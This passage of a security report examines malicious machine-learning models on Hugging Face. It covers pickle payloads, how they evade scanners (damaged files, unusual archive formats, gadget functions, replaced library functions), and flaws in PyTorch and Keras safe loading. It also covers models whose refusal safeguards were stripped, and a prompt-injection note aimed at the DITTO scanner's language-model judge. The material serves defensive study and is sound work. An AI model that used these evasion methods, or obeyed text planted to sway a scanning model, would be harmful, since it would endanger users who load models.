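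The researchers then examined how this code loaded 289 of the flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a model in a way that matched the danger in its scan report, such as opening a flagged pickle file without a safeguard. In 48 places, the developer had also set `trust_remote_code=True`. Nguyen and colleagues read the code without running it and counted any call that left out a protective setting as unsafe. Current versions of PyTorch keep the protection on when the setting is left out, so the number of programs at risk is probably smaller.

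**None of the recurring code patterns checked a flagged model's provenance, such as its hash or signature, before loading it.** Nguyen and colleagues used a program to find common ways developers handle the name of a flagged model, and reduced the results to 195 patterns. Developers usually passed the name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some code loaded the model only under certain conditions, but these concerned things like which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk.

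This method finds common habits, so it could overlook a few careful projects. It would also miss checks outside the code, such as a company's own store of approved models. But the result is good evidence that checks on models are unusual in public code, and it fits with how few publishers sign their models.

### Are the flagged models "vulnerable"?

The evidence does not show that the models as a group are either vulnerable, as the study's title calls them, or "confirmed malicious artifacts", as its text calls them in one place.

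Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that Insights DB labels models "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Suspicious", and that anyone can dispute a result. The labels cover quite different findings. The company's record for a test repository, *ScanMe / Models*, lists a Keras file as "Suspicious" because it contains a layer that can run code, and a pickle file as "Unsafe" because the scanner detected code that would run when the file is loaded. Nguyen and colleagues relied on these automatic labels and acknowledged that the labels may be unreliable.

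Some of the flagged models are almost certainly harmless, including Hugging Face's own test model and YOLO11, an official model from Ultralytics. A scanner may have flagged YOLO11 for the same harmless use of `getattr` that JFrog found in another YOLO model. If 96% of the flags in the study were false alarms, as in JFrog's review, only about 680 of the 16,977 models would be real threats, and many of those would be demonstrations. This is only a rough estimate, because JFrog reviewed a different set of flags.

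The weakness is in the program that would load an attacker's replacement for an ordinary pickle file without checking it. The original file is not "vulnerable" in the usual sense of having a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The study's findings show how easily a malicious update to a popular model could spread, even if most of the models on the list are harmless today.

### Who has been harmed?

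None of these studies counted victims, and there is little other evidence. Users reported one of star23's models to Hugging Face as dangerous. JFrog took this to mean that they had been victims, but they may instead have noticed the payload, or a warning about it, before loading the model. The evidence from the fake Qwen2 campaign is better. Pluto Security saw nine machines mining, which shows that the attack worked, but not on how many computers in total.

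Download counts don't show how many ordinary users have downloaded a malicious model, because security companies and researchers also download models to inspect them, and some organisations copy almost everything. Zhao and colleagues worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, with a copy of nearly all of Hugging Face. Their system collected the malicious models along with the rest and analysed the files without running them. A new malicious model may therefore gain downloads before any ordinary user has found it.

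The payload may also fail. Ali and Case ran 84 models from the test collection. Four had payloads that worked only on Windows, and another four failed because of coding errors or missing files. Other downloads do no harm because the user's software blocks the payload or the user never opens the file.

Download counts can also understate how far a model has spread, because a company may download it once and copy it to hundreds of servers. Casey and colleagues noted that in 2024 Hugging Face reported only the previous 30 days of downloads, so an older malicious model could have had many more than its page showed. Better estimates would have to come from the attackers' servers, payments or victims. But victims have little reason to publish what happened, and some may never find out they were attacked.

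### Free hosting for malware

Some criminals use Hugging Face only to store or advertise malware. Their victims may have no interest in AI, so these cases don't belong in a count of malicious models.

According to The Hacker News, JFrog traced the 3,501 Spaces that advertised fake game cheats in December 2026 to 175 Hugging Face accounts. Most of the accounts were created in 2025, and attackers appeared to have hijacked some of them. The Spaces sent visitors to repositories on GitHub, where new accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars to make the projects look popular.

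JFrog investigated one page offering a supposed tool for the game Roblox. Visitors could paste a command into Windows or download an installer. JFrog could not recover what the command would have fetched. The installer contained a program designed to steal browser passwords and logged-in sessions from Roblox and the game store Steam.

The program looked up the address of its control server in a record on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker had already changed this address 14 times, so blocking one server would not have stopped the program for long. Looking up the address leaves no public trace, so investigators can't use the blockchain to count infected computers.

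The same accounts also held 201 model repositories, none of which contained a model. Some held copies of the advertising pages and others were empty. Counting these repositories as malicious models could inflate the total by 201.

Other attackers use the hub to store malware and stolen files. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found repositories that supplied malware for Windows, Linux and Android. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes a JavaScript package, `js-logger-pack`, whose installation script fetched its payload from a public Hugging Face repository. The malware then uploaded stolen files to the attacker's private datasets on the same site, much as the ARTEX agent's payload was designed to do. A scanner that checks only model files would miss much of this material.

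### Models meant for use against others

A model can also be safe for the person who downloads it but dangerous to other people. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. One common tag, "abliterated", means that someone found the part of the model that makes it refuse requests and disabled it.

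This is far more than any count of models that attack their users, but the figure depends on tags that publishers choose. It leaves out modified models without such a tag and includes many that people may want for harmless purposes. The two dangers can also overlap, as with the Mir2k models, whose publisher attracted victims by promising an "uncensored" model.

Some publishers openly advertise models for cyberattacks. One publisher says it tested its version of GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, by having it write working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it wrote a working exploit for known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

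Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that such a collection was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought offering finished models to everyone made misuse easier. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, replied that the process only makes a model answer questions and does not show what anyone will do with the answers.

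Security teams sometimes need a model that will handle attack code, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July. A standard open model was enough for them, so their experience is a better argument for open models than for removing safeguards.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "offensive cyber" in its name. The same creator continued to offer another version without safeguards, under nearly the same name but without those words. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why similar models were still available. If the company judges a model's purpose mainly by its publisher's description, publishers can comply by changing the description.

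## How well do scanners find malicious files?

Scanners catch most crude attacks in pickle files, but researchers who try to get past them usually succeed. Scanners also raise so many false alarms that people have good reason to stop reading the warnings.

### What happens after an upload

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. By July 2026 it was showing results from five scanners:

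| Scanner | Added | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, a free antivirus program maintained by Cisco | By 2022 | Known malware and, since a later update, dangers specific to model files |
| PickleScan, an open-source tool | By 2022 | The functions that a pickle file fetches |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | October 2024 | Attacks in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | March 2025 | What the code inside a model or configuration file would do |
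| VirusTotal | October 2025 | Results from dozens of antivirus programs |

Hugging Face added the pickle scan because ClamAV did not detect pickle attacks at the time. VirusTotal (2025) presented its results as a way for users to learn about a risk before downloading a file.

Scan results appear as a badge next to each file on the repository's page. For a pickle file, the page also lists the functions the file fetches and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face keeps a test repository, *unsafe-model*, with a file that fetches `exec`. A warning above the files says that one was "scanned as unsafe", and `exec` is listed in that file's entry. If a file has no badge, the scan may be waiting, running or broken, and a visitor can't tell which.

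**A flagged file usually stays available.** In May 2026 Ali reported the model that ran commands and contacted outside servers through port 443. Hugging Face had already marked it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. People who load models from code may not see the warning. In 2024 Protect AI found that a program could download and load a flagged model without showing a warning, and that the banner on the web page appeared inconsistently.

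According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options for the pickle format: ban it, do nothing, or look for a middle way. It chose to scan files and warn users. Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

### Allowlists and denylists

Most scanners are static, which means they inspect a file without loading it. A static pickle scanner reads the file's instructions in order and records the name of each function they fetch. For the file that prints "hello", it would record one name, `print`. The scanner then compares the names with a list.

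A denylist is a list of forbidden functions, such as `exec` and the functions that run system commands. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on one. A denylist can miss malicious files because Python and its add-on libraries contain many ordinary-looking functions that call a forbidden one internally. When Checkmarx reported several of these in 2024, PickleScan's author quickly added them to its denylist, and ModelScan copied the fixes. Checkmarx then found another in Python itself and one more in PyTorch, and concluded that the Python ecosystem is too large for a denylist to cover.

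A scanner that uses an allowlist flags any function not on the list, even one that nobody has used in an attack. But harmless models use functions from many libraries, and those libraries keep changing. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, permits only a few basic Python functions by default, so it flags nearly every real model. A longer list would raise fewer alarms but would need constant updates. PickleBall, from Kellas and colleagues, builds a separate list for each library.

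PickleScan combines the two lists. It reports forbidden functions as dangerous and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. Liu and colleagues think most users can't do this, because many functions an attacker could use have harmless-sounding names.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in their sample of recent popular repositories. The site labelled 5,840 files "safe" and 2,998, about a third, "caution", a warning that leaves the decision to the user. It gave the strongest label, "unsafe", to 21 files. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of the YOLO image model that used `getattr` in the harmless way JFrog had described a year earlier.

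A more basic weakness of both kinds of list is that a function's name doesn't show how a file will use it. JFrog found a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe, although loading it used a normal function of the Transformers library to fetch and load a second, malicious model. In another case, code inside a layer of a TensorFlow model opened the Windows calculator, which proved that the model could run any command. Scanners marked it only as "suspicious", the label they gave to every model with that type of layer, because they didn't examine the code inside.

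JFrog's scanner extracts the code inside a model file and checks how it is used. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog built it to reduce false alarms, since such code is often harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that either company may mark a model as dangerous when the other does not, so users can see contradictory results.

### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. It named the evasion technique "nullifAI". Each model contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell to a fixed address.

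The two files were compressed in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual zip format, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why PickleScan missed them. The pickle data inside them was also damaged at a point shortly after the payload.

To see whether the damage alone could hide an attack, the researchers made a harmless test pickle that wrote a short text file to disk. PickleScan correctly warned about it. They then added one stray byte near the end of the pickle and scanned it again. This time PickleScan stopped with an error and did not mention the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when they loaded the damaged file, but only after writing the text file.

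PickleScan had checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python follows each instruction as it reads it.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to find threats in damaged files. The models were probably a test, since they did not imitate anything popular. They were also compressed with 7z, which PyTorch's normal loading function could not open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. The flaw with damaged files was more serious, because attackers could exploit it without 7z compression.

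### When the scanner and the loader disagree

The nullifAI case is an example of a more general flaw. A scanner unpacks and reads files with different code from the library that will load the model. If the two programs treat a file differently, the scanner may miss a pickle that the library will run.

The same flaw helped the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 avoid detection. Its weights were in the old tar format, which PyTorch could still open. Static scanners expected a zip archive and either failed to read the file or skipped it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. When Ali found the model, every scan result on its page was either "No issue" or "Queued".

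Liu and colleagues tested the problem systematically on four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service.

| What they tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routes by which a library can reach a pickle | 22 | All four scanners missed 19 |
| Files designed to make a scanner crash or stop | 9 | Seven evaded all four scanners |
| Functions that an attacker could use, or that help hide an attack | 133 | 89% evaded the best scanner, and nearly all evaded the others |

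The researchers deliberately used the most obvious payload for the 22 routes, a direct call to run a system command. Any of the scanners would have recognised it in a plain pickle file, so the 19 failures show that the scanners did not find or unpack the pickle. Protect AI's service did best but handled only three routes, one of them incompletely.

The 133 functions came from Python itself and three common libraries, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. About half could run any code the attacker chose, and most of the rest could read or write files. The scanners could read the pickle files but did not recognise these functions as dangerous.

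Liu and colleagues found most of these functions automatically. Their program searched the libraries for candidates, and a language model then wrote 108 working attacks, of which 104 passed a manual check. They found the other 29 functions by hand. Denylists are hard to keep current because an attacker can search a new library as soon as it appears.

The result for Hugging Face's scanner slightly understates the protection users get. Even when the scanner does not call a file unsafe, the site lists unfamiliar functions, which might make an attentive visitor suspicious.

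Protect AI accepted some of the reports, improved its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. More than 40 other reports were awaiting review when the researchers published their study. Keras and Nvidia each closed a route in their own software, but scanners still have to cover the routes that TorchServe and Nvidia left open.

Later tests suggest that the open-source scanners have been slow to catch up. In 2026 another team tested current versions on 57 of the function-based attacks. PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan detected none. Qin and colleagues tried PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven of the files that exploit differences in loading, and all three failed to scan any of them. A failed scan is not a clean result, but Hugging Face shows it only as a missing badge.

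### ShadowPickle

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), who repeated those attacks, also designed their own in *ShadowPickle*. They put malicious code into each of 1,000 harmless models in three ways, producing 3,000 malicious models. They compared these with 3,000 popular text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models detected | Harmless models flagged |
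|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Both lists | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist applied during loading | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records what it does | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Fickling detected every malicious model, but this is of little use because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. ModelTracer, the tool that Casey and colleagues used in their 2024 survey, did best overall. This dynamic scanner runs the model and monitors its behaviour, so it doesn't need to recognise a function's name. Dynamic scanning requires an isolated environment, however, and takes more computing power than reading the file. A payload can also stay inactive if it detects a test environment.

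All three attacks rely on code outside the pickle file. The victim has to install a package or download an extra file, and the pickle then calls a function from it. In the hardest variant to detect, a malicious package replaces a trusted function with an altered one of the same name. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist of function names, so it stopped only 39 of the 1,000 models that used this variant.

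This requirement makes the attack less alarming than it looks from the numbers. Someone who can persuade a victim to install a malicious package can usually run code on that computer already. But some model pages do ask users to install packages. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing required packages among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The attack shows that scanning a model file can't establish that it is safe to load on a computer where other software may have been altered.

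The researchers also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. None of its five scanners detected the variant with the replaced function. PickleScan marked the other two variants as suspicious because they used functions it did not recognize, and the other four scanners missed them.

ClamAV did poorly on older attacks too. Pradhan and colleagues compared four published examples, three of them based on earlier techniques, and ClamAV detected none. VirusTotal detected one, which only one of its 77 antivirus programs flagged. Although the sample is small, these misses show that ClamAV does not provide the "comprehensive protection" that Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, described when Cisco announced ClamAV's update for AI models.

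Users of other hubs may get even less warning. ModelScope and GitHub, where people also share models, had no scanner for model files. OpenCSG, a smaller hub, had one, but it did not scan the researchers' repository.

### DITTO: checking how a function is used

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms with DITTO, a scanner they introduced in October 2026. It processes a file in four steps:

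1. **Find the pickle.** DITTO lets the real library, such as PyTorch, unpack the model, and takes over just before the library would run the pickle. It therefore reads the same instructions that the library would have followed.
2. **Imitate the load.** It works through the instructions but does not carry out any that could be dangerous. It records which function the file would have called, with which arguments, and what would have happened to the result.
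3. **Remove the routine steps.** An average record has 2,995 steps, most of them ordinary parts of rebuilding a model. DITTO keeps the steps connected to a possible danger, about 404 on average.
4. **Judge the purpose.** A language model reads the shortened record and decides whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

This lets DITTO distinguish between harmless and malicious uses of the same function, such as `getattr`.

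The researchers tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The malicious ones included files from Hugging Face, attacks from earlier studies and two that the researchers had invented. They calculated the error rates only from the files that each scanner managed to read:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
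| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

PickleScan missed no malicious files in Qin and colleagues' test, but it detected none of the 3,000 malicious models in Pradhan and colleagues' ShadowPickle test. The attacks were different, and the scoring probably was too. Qin and colleagues apparently counted a warning about an unfamiliar function as a detection, which would explain why PickleScan also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless files. Pradhan and colleagues seem to have counted only definite findings. PickleScan's apparent accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether a user treats its weaker warnings as alarms.

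DITTO did much better than the other scanners, but 92 malicious models are a small sample. A scanner that missed 3% of malicious files would still catch all 92 in about one of 16 such tests. The researchers also knew most of the attacks when they designed DITTO, and they did not test it on the ShadowPickle models. Because DITTO reads the pickle but not the other software on the user's computer, it might well approve a call to a trusted function that someone had replaced.

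DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The main results came from a version of DeepSeek. DITTO made no mistakes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI. Most of the files it missed were obvious demonstrations that did no damage.

Over three runs with DeepSeek, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, the language model described the file as harmless but classified it as malicious. In the other 13, the record did not contain enough information to determine whether the file was malicious, and the model classified it as malicious as a precaution.

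An attacker could also try to influence the language model by writing instructions to it in the file. Qin and colleagues tested this once, with a note telling the model to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. They acknowledge that one test is very little evidence. A person can still check DITTO's decision against the recorded steps, which do not depend on the language model.

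### Why most alarms would still be false

Even a scanner with low error rates would produce mostly false alarms on a large hub, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose that a hub has 3 million repositories, roughly as many as Hugging Face, and that 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
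| Flagged | 285 | 29,997 | 30,282 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 2,969,703 | 2,969,718 |
| Total | 300 | 2,999,700 | 3,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged repositories would be malicious. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take a reviewer about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

The share of alarms that are correct depends somewhat on the assumed rate of malicious models. At the rate Ali and Case found, 1 in 2,600, about 1 alarm in 28 would be correct. Their count of malicious models included many demonstrations, so the share of alarms about real attacks would be lower.

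Catching every malicious repository would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, since it would add only 15 correct alarms. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the hub would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 harmless repositories. None of the studies tested enough harmless models to show that a scanner can do this. ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 3,000 models, but that is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one several times higher, since a scanner with either rate could raise none.

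A hub could instead run a second scanner on everything the first one flags. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 271 malicious and 300 harmless repositories flagged, few enough for a small team to review. In practice, scanners tend to make the same mistakes. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", so using one to check another would have removed none of those false alarms.

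The second scanner has to work differently, for example by running the model or by examining how it uses each function. DITTO would suit this role because it cleared most of the harmless models that the other scanners wrongly flagged. On one computer, at 4.2 seconds per file, it could check 30,000 flagged files in about a day and a half, but checking one file from each of 3 million repositories would take nearly five months.

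False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company that uses 200 public models than for the hub. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would expect about two, and it could investigate both or choose other models. If the hub deleted everything its scanner flagged, it would remove almost 30,000 harmless repositories along with 285 malicious ones. This is probably one reason Hugging Face warns users about flagged files and leaves most of them online.

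## How far do safer formats and restricted loaders help?

Safer formats and restricted loaders stop most attacks in which a model file runs code, including previously unseen ones. Unlike scanners, they don't have to detect malicious content, because they limit what a file can make the computer do. However, they also prevent some harmless models from loading, and they protect only against the model file, not the rest of the repository.

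### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. The format stores tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. A model's weights are a collection of tensors. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header and then the data:

1. **Length.** Eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number.
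2. **Header.** This is text in JSON, a common format for structured data. It gives each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
3. **Data.** The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

Suppose a file contains one tensor, a table with two rows and three columns, and each number takes up 32 bits, or 4 bytes. The six numbers need 24 bytes, so the data runs from position 0 to position 24. Hugging Face counts these positions from the start of the data, not from the start of the file. The header would be:

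`{"table":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

"F32" stands for 32-bit numbers with a fractional part. This header has 61 characters. The format allows spaces at the end of it, as Docs.rs' *Safetensors* explains, and three spaces bring it to 64. The whole file is then 96 bytes long:

| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, which is the header's length |
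| 8 to 71 | The header and its three spaces |
| 72 to 95 | Six numbers of four bytes each |

To load the file, the library reads the length and then the header, and turns the 24 bytes of data into a 2-by-3 table. It also checks the header, and its code on Docs.rs includes errors for a header over 100 megabytes and for a tensor whose shape and type don't fit its positions. If this header gave the shape as 2 by 4, the numbers would need 32 bytes, and the library would reject the file.

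Safetensors has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes, so an attacker can't put instructions in the file for the library to run. If an attacker names a tensor `os.system`, the library treats the name as a label, and if they store a program in the data, it loads the bytes as numbers. To run code, the attacker would need a bug in the library or another program that extracts the bytes and runs them.

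### What the auditors found

In March 2023 Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity. The audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. This is good evidence that the design is safe, but two consultants did the work in a week, and the library has changed since.

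One problem was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model to create a file that different programs would load as different models. Hugging Face then changed the library to reject extra data.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems within weeks. It reversed its fix for the remaining one, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

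Some weak points remain in third-party software for the format. The JSON standard doesn't specify what a program should do if a name appears twice in a header. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but another program might keep the first or last entry, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face clarified its documentation. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON in a later version of the format and starting each file with a fixed signature and a version number, but the documented layout still begins with the header's length.

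The auditors warned that a script for converting PyTorch models to safetensors opened the old pickle files without any restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step to the script. Less than a year later, HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's own conversion service.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that safetensors also excludes the model's architecture, which may put some developers off. The code for the architecture has to come from elsewhere. Users who get it from Transformers are trusting a well-known library, but those who get it from the model's repository have to allow remote code and lose much of the format's security benefit.

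### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch users can load many pickle files more safely with `weights_only=True`. In this mode, `torch.load` still follows the file's instructions but permits only a short allowlist of functions, enough to rebuild tensors and simple Python objects such as numbers and text. If the file contains a call to any other function, loading stops with an error before that function runs. The small files that Rapid7 found should trigger this error.

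PyTorch introduced its weights-only loading mode in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6, in early 2025. Developers can add functions to the mode's allowlist, but they have to judge for themselves whether a function is safe.

In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even with the restricted loading mode switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The researcher who reported it noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. Users who relied on that advice were exposed, and may have opened files they would otherwise have avoided. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also made the mode the default.

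PyTorch disclosed another flaw in January 2026. The restricted loader did not properly check some pickle instructions or the description of the stored data, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes this, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two Debian releases, which include PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Many people install PyTorch from other sources, but those who use their operating system's copy may wait a long time for a fix.

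The mode also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that wasn't on the allowlist. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the missing functions came from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

Some libraries avoid the errors by switching off PyTorch's restricted loading mode. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading functions, so its users may never see the setting. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* lists one of these calls as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-3071.

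### Keras safe mode

A `.keras` file is a zip archive that contains a model's weights and a layer-by-layer description of its structure in JSON. One kind of layer, called Lambda, can contain Python code written by the publisher. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, blocks this code from loading.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, looked for ways around safe mode by reading Keras's source code. They found the flaws listed for 2025 in this table, one of which JFrog discovered independently. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) and Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) describe the two from 2026:

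| Vulnerability | How code got past safe mode | Keras version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | The file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, including one that runs system commands | Fixed in 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own functions, including one that switched safe mode off | Fixed after 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored the setting, without a warning, when loading the older `.h5` format | Fixed in 3.11.3 |
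| CVE-2026-1462 | A layer could load a separate TensorFlow model, whose code ran when someone used the model | Found in 3.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Some functions treated a setting that nobody had chosen as if the user had switched safe mode off | Found in 3.14.0 |

Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, writing that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Google declined to fix the `.h5` flaw, but the Keras team later fixed it. Safe mode is worth leaving on, but its record over the past two years gives little reason to rely on it when loading a stranger's model.

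Safetensors and Keras both use JSON, which cannot run code by itself, but their loaders use it differently. The safetensors library uses it to find the model's numbers, whereas Keras looks up the Python classes and functions named in it and builds objects from them. Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, also uses JSON to describe Python objects, and Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to run code through the Skops library. They uploaded test attacks for all three to Hugging Face, with its permission. Hugging Face labelled two of the files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

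A setting's name can make people too confident. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and asked how comfortable they would feel running them. For a Keras script, average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's setting, which has a less reassuring name, raised average comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers may not apply to developers in general, but the Keras effect was large.

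### PickleBall

PyTorch applies the same default allowlist to every model, whereas PickleBall tailors one to each library. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall works out from the library's source code which functions a legitimate file could need:

1. It starts with the class that the library uses for its models.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that this method returns to the list. Otherwise, it adds the class itself.
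3. It finds the other classes that the model could contain, such as those of its layers, and examines them in the same way.
4. It stops when it finds no new classes.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may fetch and what it may call. For Flair, a file may fetch 1,186 classes and functions but call only 62 of them. When a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains, for example, unneeded notes about its training.

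The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's mode came from a few libraries that save whole Python objects. For example, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, while PyTorch's mode loaded none. Such libraries made up much of the test, which probably explains why PyTorch's mode failed more often in it than in the survey of 1,426 repositories.

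Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 44 were YOLO models. Many of these files refer to parts of the library by names that don't match its source code. More consistent naming could therefore prevent most of the failures without weakening the protection.

PickleBall usually took about 14 seconds to create the lists for a library, and increased loading time by an average of 2.6%. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, which could discourage ordinary users. Library developers could do this work once and publish the lists with each release.

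PickleBall's perfect result on malicious models is limited evidence of its security, because none of the models was designed to defeat it. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of them from earlier scans of Hugging Face and built the other two to evade scanners. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions in an unexpected way. The researchers knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. PickleBall also trusts the library, so it would not stop the ShadowPickle attack that replaces a trusted function.

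### How much still depends on pickle

Kellas and colleagues counted more than 400 million monthly downloads from repositories with only pickle models, which included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports a larger total for all popular repositories containing pickle models: 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. That total overstates dependence on pickle, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which Transformers loads in preference to pickle.

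Popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 depend on pickle much less, but Qin and colleagues still found it in 9.3% of them, which together held 9,544 pickle-based files. The most popular of these, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads in a month. Newer formats also don't protect programs that still load older models.

Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the repository for people with older software. Anyone who loads that version gets no benefit from the conversion. Users are also slow to update their software. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after Keras fixed its first safe-mode flaw in version 3.9, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

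Libraries such as Flair and Ultralytics would find it harder to move to safetensors, because their model files contain whole objects with settings and custom parts. They would have to save the weights separately and rebuild everything else in their own code. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

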